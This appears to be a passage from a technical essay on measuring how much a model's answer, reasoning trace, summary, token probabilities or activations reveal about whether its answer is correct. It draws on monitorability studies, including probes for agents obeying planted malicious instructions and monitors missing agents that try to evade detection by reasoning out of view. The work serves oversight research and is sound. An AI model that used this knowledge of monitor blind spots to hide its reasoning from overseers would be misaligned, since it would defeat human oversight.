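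The choice of layer hardly mattered in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments. The three late layers they tried scored 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 on one model, and between 0.794 and 0.796 on the other. Carmichael (2026) chose layers more cautiously in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, which uses probes to predict a model's loss on single tokens. He shortlisted layers using one random initialisation of the probe, then chose among them by their average score over seven others, so that a layer wouldn't be chosen because of one lucky initialisation.

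Even a careful search may miss a better design, so Goyal and colleagues treat the best score at each level as a lower bound on what that level allows. The difference between two such scores could be larger or smaller than the true difference between the levels. If the evaluator spent a month on activation features and an afternoon on word counts, the measured gap is probably too large.

### Comparing two levels on the same runs

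Computing AUROC only requires counting pairs. In the earlier example with three correct and two wrong runs, five of the six pairs were in order. A tie counts as half a pair, so if the sixth pair had been tied, the AUROC would have been 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

To compare two access levels, the evaluator computes this figure for each on the same test runs and subtracts. In an invented example, a model answers 250 questions four times each. Of the 1,000 runs, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong, which makes 240,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong run. Nested cross-validation gives every run one score from the answer alone and another from the answer and trace together. The correct run has the higher score in 148,800 pairs using the answer alone and in 165,600 using the answer and trace.

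| Access level (invented data) | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Answer and trace | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

To compute the intervals, the evaluator resamples whole questions 2,000 times, as in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, and calculates both AUROCs and their difference on each draw. The interval for the difference excludes zero, which is evidence that the trace made a difference, even though the two levels' separate intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty is common to both levels, since a draw with many confusing questions lowers both scores, and subtracting within each draw removes that common part.

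How much this grouping widens an interval depends on how similar the runs on each question are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average score with grouped data. When the scores within each group are unrelated, the result matches the usual formula. The standard error grows as the scores become more alike, until identical scores make each group count as a single observation. In that case, the 1,000 runs would count as 250 and the standard error would double. The formula applies to averages, so resampling is simpler for AUROC.

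If the evaluator had tested on only 50 of the 250 questions, the interval would be a little over twice as wide, about −0.04 to 0.18, and the result would be inconclusive.

This method holds the fitted predictors fixed, although a different training sample would have given different weights. Repeating the procedure with new random folds shows how much that matters. When the true difference is zero, each interval also has a 5% chance of excluding it. With five levels there are four steps to test, so the chance of at least one false finding would be 19% if the tests were independent.

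The scores being compared also have to come from the same runs. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, some of the language-model monitors' replies contained no usable verdict, so the researchers compared two conditions only on solutions where the monitor gave a valid verdict in both. A linear predictor always returns a score, but its features can be missing, for instance when a summary comes back empty. Those cases have to be handled the same way at every level.

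### When calibration or false alarms matter more

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an evaluator multiplied every weighted sum by ten, a predicted probability of 0.60 would become 0.98, but the AUROC would stay the same. A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 runs with a prediction near 0.8 are correct.

Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability itself. Suppose it costs $2 to have a person check an answer and $30 to use a wrong one. Checking pays off when the probability of an error is above 1 in 15, but someone using an uncalibrated predictor can't tell which answers exceed that threshold. Common fitting shortcuts can destroy calibration. Mehrafarin and Konstas train on equal numbers of successes and failures, although only 17% of the activations from one of their models were successes.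 A predicted probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a real chance of success of about 0.17. This does no harm to their results because they report only AUROC, but anyone who used the probabilities would have to correct them first.

Another problem is that a predictor with a high AUROC can miss every wrong run when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a monitor flags the runs with the lowest correctness scores and may flag at most 5% of correct runs. If ten of 100 correct runs score below every wrong run and the other 90 score above every wrong run, the AUROC is 0.90. But the monitor must flag those ten correct runs before it reaches any wrong ones, so it detects no wrong runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

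This happens with real probes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes on other targets, such as whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in its input. One probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

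An evaluator needs at least 59 independent correct runs to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The strictest choice is to raise an alarm only when a run looks more suspicious than every run in a calibration set of *m* correct runs. The future false-alarm rate then exceeds 5% only if none of the *m* runs is among the most suspicious-looking 5% of correct runs. This has a probability of 0.95ᵐ, which is below 5% only when *m* is at least 59. Because the runs must be independent, an evaluator with four runs per question needs correct runs on 59 different questions. Gao had 23 independent cases in one test and set no threshold.

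False alarms also add up over repeated runs. Suppose a reviewer looks at a question whenever any of its runs triggers an alarm. If false alarms are independent and occur in 5% of correct runs, a question with ten correct runs has a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

AUROC is a good summary of how much a level of access helps in general. For a monitor with limited review capacity, detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is more relevant, and the two measures can rank predictors differently. In Gao's exploratory test on predicting refusals, training a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate at the 10% threshold from 0.778 to 0.811.

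### Why more access can lower the score

More access can't make an ideal predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore whatever doesn't help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call this property "optional ignorance" in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Linear predictors have it too, since a weight of zero removes a feature. So adding the activations can't make the best possible linear predictor worse.

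The evaluator has a predictor fitted to a limited number of runs, not the best possible one. In the invented example, each final fit uses 200 questions, or 800 runs. If the activations add 5,120 features, there are more weights than training runs. A linear predictor can then usually reproduce any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. It will rely on directions in the activations that happen to separate these 800 runs, and most of those directions won't help predict whether the answer to a new question is correct.

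Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error, the gap between how well a family of predictors appears to do on a sample and how well it can really do. The bound depends on how flexible the family is and typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many runs would roughly halve it.

An evaluator can also use fewer features. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) predicts whether final answers are correct from 30 numbers per trace. It tracks six measures of the model's uncertainty through the trace and records five features of each: the early, middle and late averages, the slope, and how well a straight line fits. With 800 runs, a logistic regression on 30 features has about 27 runs per weight.

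A shortage of training data can be hard to notice. When Carmichael trained probes on a small model with 896 activations per token, their scores stayed near his threshold for detecting any signal until he used more than 450 tokens per activation, and reached a healthy level only above 600. Probes trained on too little data agreed closely with one another across random initialisations, which made their scores look more reliable than they were. Carmichael's probes target a faint signal that remains after he removes the effect of the model's own confidence, and a correctness probe may need far less data. Still, a low score from a probe on activations does not prove that the activations hold nothing useful.

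When a cumulative comparison uses one penalty *α* for all features, a value high enough to limit overfitting on 5,120 activations also shrinks the weights on useful text features. The evaluator can instead give each group of features its own penalty, or fit in stages. Goyal and colleagues freeze the parts of their probe trained at lower levels, then train only a new part for the added level and a small component that combines the outputs. Gao fits separate predictors on text and activations, then combines their scores. The combining step uses only scores for runs that the separate predictors did not train on, because the activation scores would otherwise look nearly perfect and the combined predictor would give them too much weight.

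### Controls with shuffled labels

A predictor can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the evaluator wants to measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising the assignments. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

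A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have achieved most of its real-task accuracy by memorising words. Stronger penalties and smaller training sets could make such probes more selective with little loss of part-of-speech accuracy, but dropout, which randomly disables inputs during training, did not do so reliably.

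A simpler control for correctness is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, shuffles ten times and averages the results. The evaluator should move the labels of each question's four runs as a block, so that the shuffled data keep the grouping of the real data. The AUROC on held-out questions should then average close to 0.5. A clearly higher figure points to a leak, such as duplicate questions in different folds.

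Shuffling labels only within groups can show what the predictor relies on. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, activations from early in the reasoning have a higher success rate than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. They shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke any other link between activations and labels. On one model, the average AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.552, so position explains little of the original result. To test whether a correctness probe only detects long traces, an evaluator could shuffle labels among runs of similar length.

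An evaluator can also shuffle features instead of labels to tell whether the activations are useless or the predictor is overfitting. Suppose the text alone scores 0.69 and adding activations lowers the score to 0.66. The evaluator gives each run the activations of another run chosen at random and refits the predictor, which then has the same number of features but irrelevant activations. If the score falls to 0.58, the real activations do contain a signal, but the dataset is too small for the predictor to benefit from it. If the score stays at 0.66, the evaluator has no evidence that the activations help.

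Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts information from a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a control task like those Hewitt and Liang proposed. Hewitt and Liang's measure therefore ranked it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test ranked it as the most selective. The researchers question the assumption that a model's activations can't already help with a task whose labels are random. A control score is therefore easiest to interpret when shuffling has destroyed every link between the features and the labels.

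### Information that a predictor can use

Even with unlimited data, a linear predictor may miss what a stronger reader would find. Xu and colleagues give a definition of information that takes this into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that the evaluator is willing to use, such as all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about correctness, *Y*, for someone who sees the material *X* is the log loss of the best predictor in that set:

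*H*(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest expected value of −log *f*(*Y* | *X*) over all *f* in 𝒱

The *usable information* in *X* is the amount by which seeing it lowers this loss:

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it holds all the information in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a person who reads it learns almost nothing. Decrypting the message increases the information that person can use but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

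In the invented example, 60% of the runs are correct, so someone who sees nothing has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each run. If the log loss is 0.94 bits with the answer and 0.89 bits with the answer and trace, the answer provides 0.03 bits of usable information and the trace provides another 0.05. These estimates can be negative on test data because the fitted predictor is not the best one in its set.

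*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to material added to what the evaluator already has. The method fits one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the new material, then subtracts the first score from the second. The more common method compares the new material alone with the baseline alone, which doesn't measure what the new material adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that activations alone score 0.60, the text alone scores 0.69 and both together score 0.74. The common method gives −0.09, which suggests that the activations are worthless. Conditional probing gives +0.05, because the activations help identify some errors that the text features don't. When access levels are cumulative, comparing each level with the one below it is conditional probing.

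The choice of method can change a finding. Earlier work on ELMo, an older language model, had found more information about parts of speech in the first of two layers than in the second. Using the common method, Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. When they gave both probes the identity of the word, they measured 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap had come from how well each layer preserved the word itself.

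### Two bits that no weighted sum can read

A small example shows how much usable and total information can differ. Suppose a model's reasoning always reaches the right result on yes-or-no questions, but the model then states an answer at random. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the reasoning's result and the stated answer are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the stated answer is correct when they match.

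| Trace's result | Stated answer | Correct? | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | *b* |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ |
| 0 | 1 | No | *b* + *w*₂ |
| 1 | 0 | No | *b* + *w*₁ |

Pairing each correct case with each wrong one gives four equally likely pairs. Subtracting the wrong case's score from the correct case's gives four differences, −*w*₂, −*w*₁, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Every positive difference has a negative one of the same size, and a weight of zero produces two ties. With ties counted as half, the correct case scores higher in half of the pairs, so every linear score on the two bits has an AUROC of 0.5.

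If we add a summary of whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, a predictor using only that feature reaches an AUROC of 1.0. The summary adds no new information, since anyone who sees both bits can compare them, but it raises the usable information for a logistic regression from zero to one bit.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Data that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information about it but low usable information. Before concluding that a trace adds nothing, an evaluator should try features that compare parts of the run, such as whether the last result in the trace matches the final answer. In the two-bit case, adding the product of the bits as a third feature would be enough. If the bits are *a* and *c*, the score 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*ac* is 1 when they agree and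 0 when they don't.

### What this means for activations

A model computes its activations from its weights and the text in front of it, so an evaluator with the weights and the full text, including the prompt, can compute them too. Gao states this as a formal result. If *O* is everything that the evaluator can observe and the activations *A* are a fixed function of *O*, then

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

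Any rule that predicts correctness from the activations can also predict it from the text by first running the model to compute the activations. For this evaluator, activations are like the summary in the two-bit case. If they improve a linear predictor, the model has computed something from the text that a weighted sum of word counts cannot, and the improvement comes from making information already in the text easier for the predictor to use.

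Probing activations can be useful even though processing a text can never increase its mutual information with anything. A decrypted document, for example, is more useful than the encrypted version, but mutual information rates the two as equal. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues had concluded in earlier work that this limit makes probing pointless. Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

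The result depends on what the evaluator already has. A customer who gets only the answer and a summary cannot recompute the activations, because the model computed them from a trace the customer never saw, so the activations can give that customer new information about the run. Someone who has the full text but not the weights would get the results of a computation they cannot perform themselves.

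Any gain from activations over text is relative to the text-based predictor in the comparison, and a better one might close the gap. Gao therefore compares activations with the strongest text-based predictors available, some of which include forecasts from a larger language model. Even if a text-based predictor matched them, activations could still be useful because they can take less computation to use. In Gao's measurements on a model with seven billion parameters, recording one layer's activations caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time. Running a second, larger model over every transcript takes far more computation.

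## What summaries and reasoning traces add to the final answer

In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), Algaba and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers were correct at different levels of access, including summaries of its reasoning and full traces. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which cites their study, the value of summaries and traces changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader saw the prompt. A figure for what a trace adds therefore means little without a description of the reader and whether they saw the prompt. Other experiments help to explain why the value varies, although most measure something other than correctness.

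### How the prompt and the reader change a trace's value

If the evaluator can't see the prompt, a trace helps partly by revealing the question, and so how hard it is. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), correctness predictors did much worse when they had to rank runs on the same question, which suggests that they had relied heavily on recognising hard questions.

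A stronger reader can get either more or less out of a trace. In the run that answers 1 when asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the trace contains the false line 462 = 3 × 147 + 11. A word-count predictor can't detect the error. The trace is very useful to a reader that can multiply and subtract, because it can spot the error even if it couldn't have solved the whole problem. A reader that can find the greatest common divisor by itself can reject the answer without the trace. We should therefore expect a trace to add most for a reader of intermediate strength. The harder the question, the stronger that reader has to be.

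*The Answer Is Not the Argument* had eight models look for reasoning errors on hard physics questions, given the question and the full trace but no reference answer. Even some large language models got almost no useful information from the traces, and AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares how much another model's reasoning trace helps readers who already know more or less. The readers answered questions first on their own and then with parts of the trace. The paper scores the readers' own answers, so it doesn't test whether they can predict another model's correctness. The comparison covers 15,030 pairs of a reasoning model and a question, with 2,182 different questions. The reader Jev, which got 66.7% right from the question alone, gained less from the traces than two versions of the reader Luna, which got 56.0%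 and 56.5% right.

Jev may have gained less because it had less room to improve, since it started out wrong on only a third of the questions. The researchers warn that neither Jev's higher starting accuracy nor its smaller gain shows how it uses knowledge or reasoning internally. They also found that the traces spoiled some right answers as well as correcting wrong ones, so the net gains understate how many answers changed. The same can happen with a correctness predictor. If adding the trace corrects the order of 900 pairs of runs and reverses 700 that were in the right order, the AUROC reflects only the net gain of 200 pairs, although the trace changed the order of 1,600.

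### Monitors with the answer, the trace or both

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published comparison of access levels in the study that introduced their definition of monitorability. OpenAI describes the full suite as 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitors were language models, scored by g-mean squared, on which a random monitor gets 0.25.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors with three kinds of access. Monitors that saw only the actions, meaning tool calls and final answers, had middling detection scores. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and monitors that saw everything did better still.

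However, the final answer can hardly show most of the properties in these evaluations. *The First Few Tokens Matter* describes six of the evaluations. In one, the monitor must tell whether a hint influenced the model's answer to a science question. Others concern stored information about the user that can sway a recommendation, or a suggestion that pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement. There are also process evaluations, which test whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve a task, and outcome evaluations, one of which tests whether the model admits that it lacks some information or misleadingly claims to have finished.

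Suppose one model chooses option C because a hint said C, and another works out C for itself. Their answers are identical, so a monitor that sees only the answer has almost no evidence of which model used the hint, and a trace that mentions the hint helps a lot. But anyone able to solve the problem can judge correctness from the question and answer alone. A trace could therefore add much less when the task is to predict correctness than when it is to detect reliance on a hint, at least if the monitor is strong. Guan and colleagues' ranking is good evidence that traces contain information that answers lack, but it doesn't show how much a trace improves correctness prediction.

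OpenAI has released the evaluations that don't rely on private or restricted data, along with code for the metric. Outside researchers could use these to repeat part of the comparison on open-weight models and, where a task has a known answer, grade the same runs for correctness. They would have to run the models themselves, because the accompanying code only demonstrates the procedure on made-up model and monitor outputs.

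### Longer traces and hidden ones

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, describes two practical consequences. A smaller model run at higher reasoning effort can match a larger model's capabilities and be easier to monitor, but it takes more computation, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". A monitor can also ask a model follow-up questions, and the additional reasoning in its replies makes it substantially easier to monitor.

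Neither raising the reasoning effort nor asking follow-up questions shows whether the longer traces in a fixed set of runs are more informative. Raising the effort produces new runs. Replies to follow-up questions come after the original run has ended, so evaluators should treat them as a separate access level. Within a fixed set, long traces tend to come from hard questions. A predictor that rates answers with long traces as likely to be wrong may therefore do well without using the traces' content, and an evaluator could mistake this for evidence that the content of long traces is especially useful. Including trace length as a separate feature makes it easier to distinguish the predictive value of length from that of content.

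*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares hidden and visible reasoning more directly. Monitors read transcripts of AI agents with or without the reasoning, and the study measures the percentage of runs they fail to catch. This again tests detecting behaviour, not predicting correct answers.

METR's design shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of access when companies control it. METR counts both raw and summarized traces as visible reasoning, because only summaries are available for some models. Comparing hidden with visible reasoning therefore doesn't measure how much worse a monitor does with a summary than with the raw trace. At OpenAI's request, METR also used only OpenAI monitors on the GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning. If an average for hidden reasoning includes other companies' monitors and the average for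 visible reasoning doesn't, the difference reflects both access and the choice of monitors. Comparing only monitors that read both kinds of transcript avoids this.

METR notes that hiding the reasoning also puts models that don't reason before they answer at a disadvantage. The models in this test are trying to avoid being caught, and the monitor sees everything a non-reasoning model writes, whereas a reasoning model can do much of its work out of view.

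### How much of a trace's value is the answer

A trace usually states the answer at the end, and that line can account for most of the trace's value to a reader. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this by giving a model different parts of a reasoning trace and counting how often its own answer exactly matched the correct one. The test used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. With only the final line of the trace, the score stayed within 2.0 percentage points of the score with the full trace. Removing only the final line lowered the score by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

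The final line of a reasoning trace adds little for an evaluator who already has the model's answer. Any evidence in the trace about whether the answer is correct must come from the earlier lines, which may contain a false step, an unresolved doubt, or a failed check.

Carlon and colleagues, who also worked on the observability-ladder study, stopped Qwen3-14B after different numbers of tokens on MMLU-Pro. More than three-quarters of the model's total accuracy gain came in the first 2,048 tokens.

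They also found that a finished trace gives a more accurate answer than an unfinished one of the same length. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have settings for reasoning effort. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort runs that the researchers had cut off at the same length. If evaluators fit traces to a reader's input limit by keeping only the beginning, long traces will lose their conclusions and short ones won't, so the reader will see a conclusion for some runs but not others. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* gives some reason to keep the end instead. In its experiments, readers saw a limited window of each trace, and on GPQA Diamond the gain over the question alone reached 10.9 points when that window came from the end.

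To check that the reasoning itself mattered, Carlon and colleagues replaced part of each trace with reasoning of equal length from another question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffled or random tokens lowered accuracy less, which suggests that coherent reasoning about the wrong question misleads a model more than nonsense does. The same swap would be a useful control in a correctness study. If a reader's score barely changes when it gets another run's trace, the reader wasn't using the original reasoning.

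*The Answer Is Not the Argument* includes the opposite test, in which monitors looked for reasoning errors while reading a solution one step at a time, without seeing later steps. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) was 0.614 on average, compared with 0.637 when they saw whole solutions. They identified the exact step of the first error in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% when they saw whole solutions. Only part of this drop can come from the missing conclusion, because the monitors also had to judge every step separately, which created more chances for a false alarm.

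In the same data, the final answer is very informative to someone who knows the correct one. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the key has a balanced accuracy of 0.888 at detecting reasoning errors. The best of the eight monitors, given the whole solution but not the key, reached 0.844. The rule does well because 83 of the 107 flawed solutions ended in a wrong answer, though it misses the other 24.

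### When a summary works better than the trace

A trace contains everything that went into its summary, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the trace as with the summary alone. A weak reader can do better with the summary, because much of the trace may mislead it. Suppose another run on the greatest common divisor problem also contains a remainder of 11, followed by "wait, 462 − 441 is 21" and the correct answer. A predictor that counts words such as "wait" may score this run as less likely to be correct than the run in which the mistake was never corrected. The summary "applied the Euclidean algorithm and obtained 21" leaves out the misleading cue.

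Among the physics solutions, all 83 with wrong answers contained a false step, but so did 24 of the 154 with correct answers. In eight of these 24, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model later repaired it. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the requested result. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

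Imagine a reader that finds every false step but can't judge whether it affected the answer. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and 24 of those with correct ones. When a reader gives only yes-or-no verdicts and ties count as half, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong runs it flags and the share of correct runs it passes:

(83/83 + 130/154) / 2 = 0.92

Now imagine summaries that leave out all 24 harmless errors but also omit 12 of the 83 harmful ones. With only these summaries, the same reader would flag 71 wrong answers and no correct ones:

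(71/83 + 154/154) / 2 = 0.93

Summaries predict correctness slightly better than the trace, even though they leave out some of the evidence. If they omitted 13 harmful errors, the trace would be slightly better. The table also shows the result if they omit 40, and how well a linear predictor could do by combining the two verdicts with more weight on the summary verdict.

| The reader sees | Summaries omit 12 of 83 harmful errors | Summaries omit 40 of 83 harmful errors |
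|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Summary alone | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The solution counts are real, but the reader and the summaries are hypothetical. Having both the summary and the trace helps because the summary shows which errors mattered, and the trace still contains the errors the summary left out. Even the poor summaries improve on the trace alone. A reader that could judge for itself which errors mattered would score 1.0 from the trace, so a summary could add nothing. This is one way the value of a summary can depend on the strength of the reader, as it did for Algaba and colleagues.

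Someone has to decide which errors in the example are harmless. If a capable language model writes the summaries, part of the higher score comes from that model's understanding of the problem. An evaluator could check this by giving the same model the trace and asking it directly whether the answer is correct. If its verdicts predict correctness as well as the summaries do, the summaries may help mainly because the model that wrote them is a stronger reader.

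*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* offers some experimental support for the idea that a short text can replace a trace, though it again measures the reader's own answers. The researchers joined the sentences from the source documents that contained the needed facts and cut the text to the length of the model's own trace. This text did about as well as the full trace on HotpotQA (within 1.5 points) and better on MuSiQue (by 2.2 to 2.7 points). But they selected the sentences using the dataset's own labels, which an ordinary summarizer doesn't have, so the experiment doesn't show how well a typical summary would do.

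A trace can also be hard to use because a much stronger model wrote it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study whether weaker models can use stronger models' reasoning. They note that safety monitoring may come to rely on weak monitors because these are cheaper. If a trace skips steps that the stronger model did not need to write out, a summary that includes them could help a weak monitor more than the trace itself. A summary that shortens the reasoning further would probably make it harder to use.

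### When a summary drops the evidence of error

Summaries tend to keep the method and the result but omit the steps in between, where errors often occur. An evaluator who can't solve the problem can't tell from a summary that gives only the method and the result whether the reasoning was sound.

Li and colleagues warn that each step between a model's internals and the explanation a user sees can lose information a monitor needs or add distortions. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* gives examples of both in commercial summaries. For Claude models, the full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary users see. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. It would be about as useful as an empty summary for predicting correctness, but a program that checks only for missing text would count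 it as normal.

Distortions can be worse than omissions because they may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. The summary that turned a hedged recollection into a definite value did no harm, because the model went on to compute that value correctly. If the recollection had been wrong, the same change would have removed the doubt that could have warned a reader. When a summary presents a check as an independent derivation, a reader might think that two separate methods agreed and trust the answer more.

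The researchers used language models to find suspicious cases and inspected the pairs of summaries and traces by hand. Their examples show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen in wrong runs, which matters most for predicting correctness. The researchers also note that providers typically use a cheaper and less capable model to write summaries. Such a model may be less able to recognise which step in a long calculation to mention.

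*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* does not score the reasoning summaries of OpenAI models. It describes a summary as "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning, with nothing reliable to assess. This makes sense if the aim is to judge the quality of a legal argument. It's a weaker reason to ignore summaries when predicting correctness, because an inaccurate record of the reasoning can still differ systematically between right and wrong answers. For example, if a summarizer wrote vaguer text whenever the reasoning was confused, vagueness would help predict mistakes even if the summary described none of them.

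An evaluator with the full traces can measure how much evidence of error the summaries lose. They would take runs with wrong answers, mark the first false step in each trace, and count how many summaries still contain that step or express doubt about it. The physics researchers have already marked the first false step for their 83 wrong answers, but they published only the labels, so anyone else would have to obtain the solutions before summarizing them. Doing the same for the 24 correct answers with a false step would show whether the summarizer drops errors equally often from both groups, which only removes detail, or drops mostly the harmless ones, which helps the reader judge the answer.

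Customers of a company that returns only summaries can't do this check because they have no trace to compare with the summary. They can still measure how well the summaries predict correctness by grading the model's answers to questions with known answers. But if the summaries predict poorly, customers can't tell whether the summaries left out useful evidence or the reasoning contained no evidence that a reader of the summaries could have used.

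## What token probabilities and activations add to the text

An evaluator with the prompt, the full trace and the answer has everything the model wrote, but not the token probabilities or activations it computed along the way. Token probabilities add much less data than activations. A 4,000-token run has 4,000 probabilities, one for each token the model chose, while the 40-layer model in the earlier example computes about 820 million activation values over the same run. If the probabilities capture most of the information about correctness that activations contain, an evaluator has little reason to ask for activations.

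### Token probabilities on their own

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to tell right from wrong solutions by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B on 200 maths problems. The log-probability of the solution had an AUROC of 0.676, about the same as the model's stated confidence (0.674). Sampling five solutions and checking how well they agreed reached 0.823, but took five times the compute. A linear probe on activations reached 0.953.

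Activations look much less valuable in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), short for "hidden-state reward model". Li and Zhu had four sizes of the model Qwen3 write eight solutions to each question in four sets of maths problems, then measured how often different methods picked a correct solution. Their method, which reads activations, beat the best simple method in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set, tied in two and lost in two. Its largest lead was 2.4 percentage points. The best simple method used token probabilities, such as the total log-probability of the solution, in most combinations, and picked the shortest solution or the one with the fewest steps in the other four.

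Li and Zhu point out that their comparison favours the simple scores, because they chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results. There was also little room for improvement where most solutions were correct, as on the school-level problems of GSM8K, where the largest model's figures were 95.4% and 95.8%. The two studies also test different abilities, because recognising hard problems helps to rank solutions to 200 different problems but not to choose among eight solutions to the same one.

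### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

Neither comparison shows what activations add for an evaluator who already has the probabilities. A probe can outperform a simple confidence score even if most of its accuracy comes from information about the model's confidence. Carmichael measured this overlap, though he predicted a model's loss on single tokens rather than the correctness of its answers. He gave models text from Wikipedia and recorded the log loss at each position. A high loss means the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, which is very different from answering a question incorrectly.

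On the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model, the scores of a linear probe had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) But loss tends to be high wherever a model is unsure, and anyone with the probabilities can see that without a probe. Carmichael therefore used *partial correlation*, which compares two quantities after removing what each shares with a third. For a probe score *s*, a loss *ℓ* and a confidence *c*, it is

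*r*(*s*, *ℓ* | *c*) = [*r*(*s*, *ℓ*) − *r*(*s*, *c*) *r*(*ℓ*, *c*)] / √([1 − *r*(*s*, *c*)²] [1 − *r*(*ℓ*, *c*)²])

Suppose the score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation controlling for confidence is (0.5 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

When Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top token and the overall size of the activation vector, GPT-2's correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. When he also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.211. So an evaluator who receives the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as that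 of the top token can recover more of the signal without activations.

A model computes its output probabilities from its final layer, so as a stricter control he trained a small neural network to predict the loss from that layer's activations and added its prediction to the existing controls. Any remaining correlation must come from something in the middle layers that this network couldn't recover from the final one. On GPT-2, the correlation at the best layer fell from 0.288 to 0.140.

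### Models where the remaining signal vanishes

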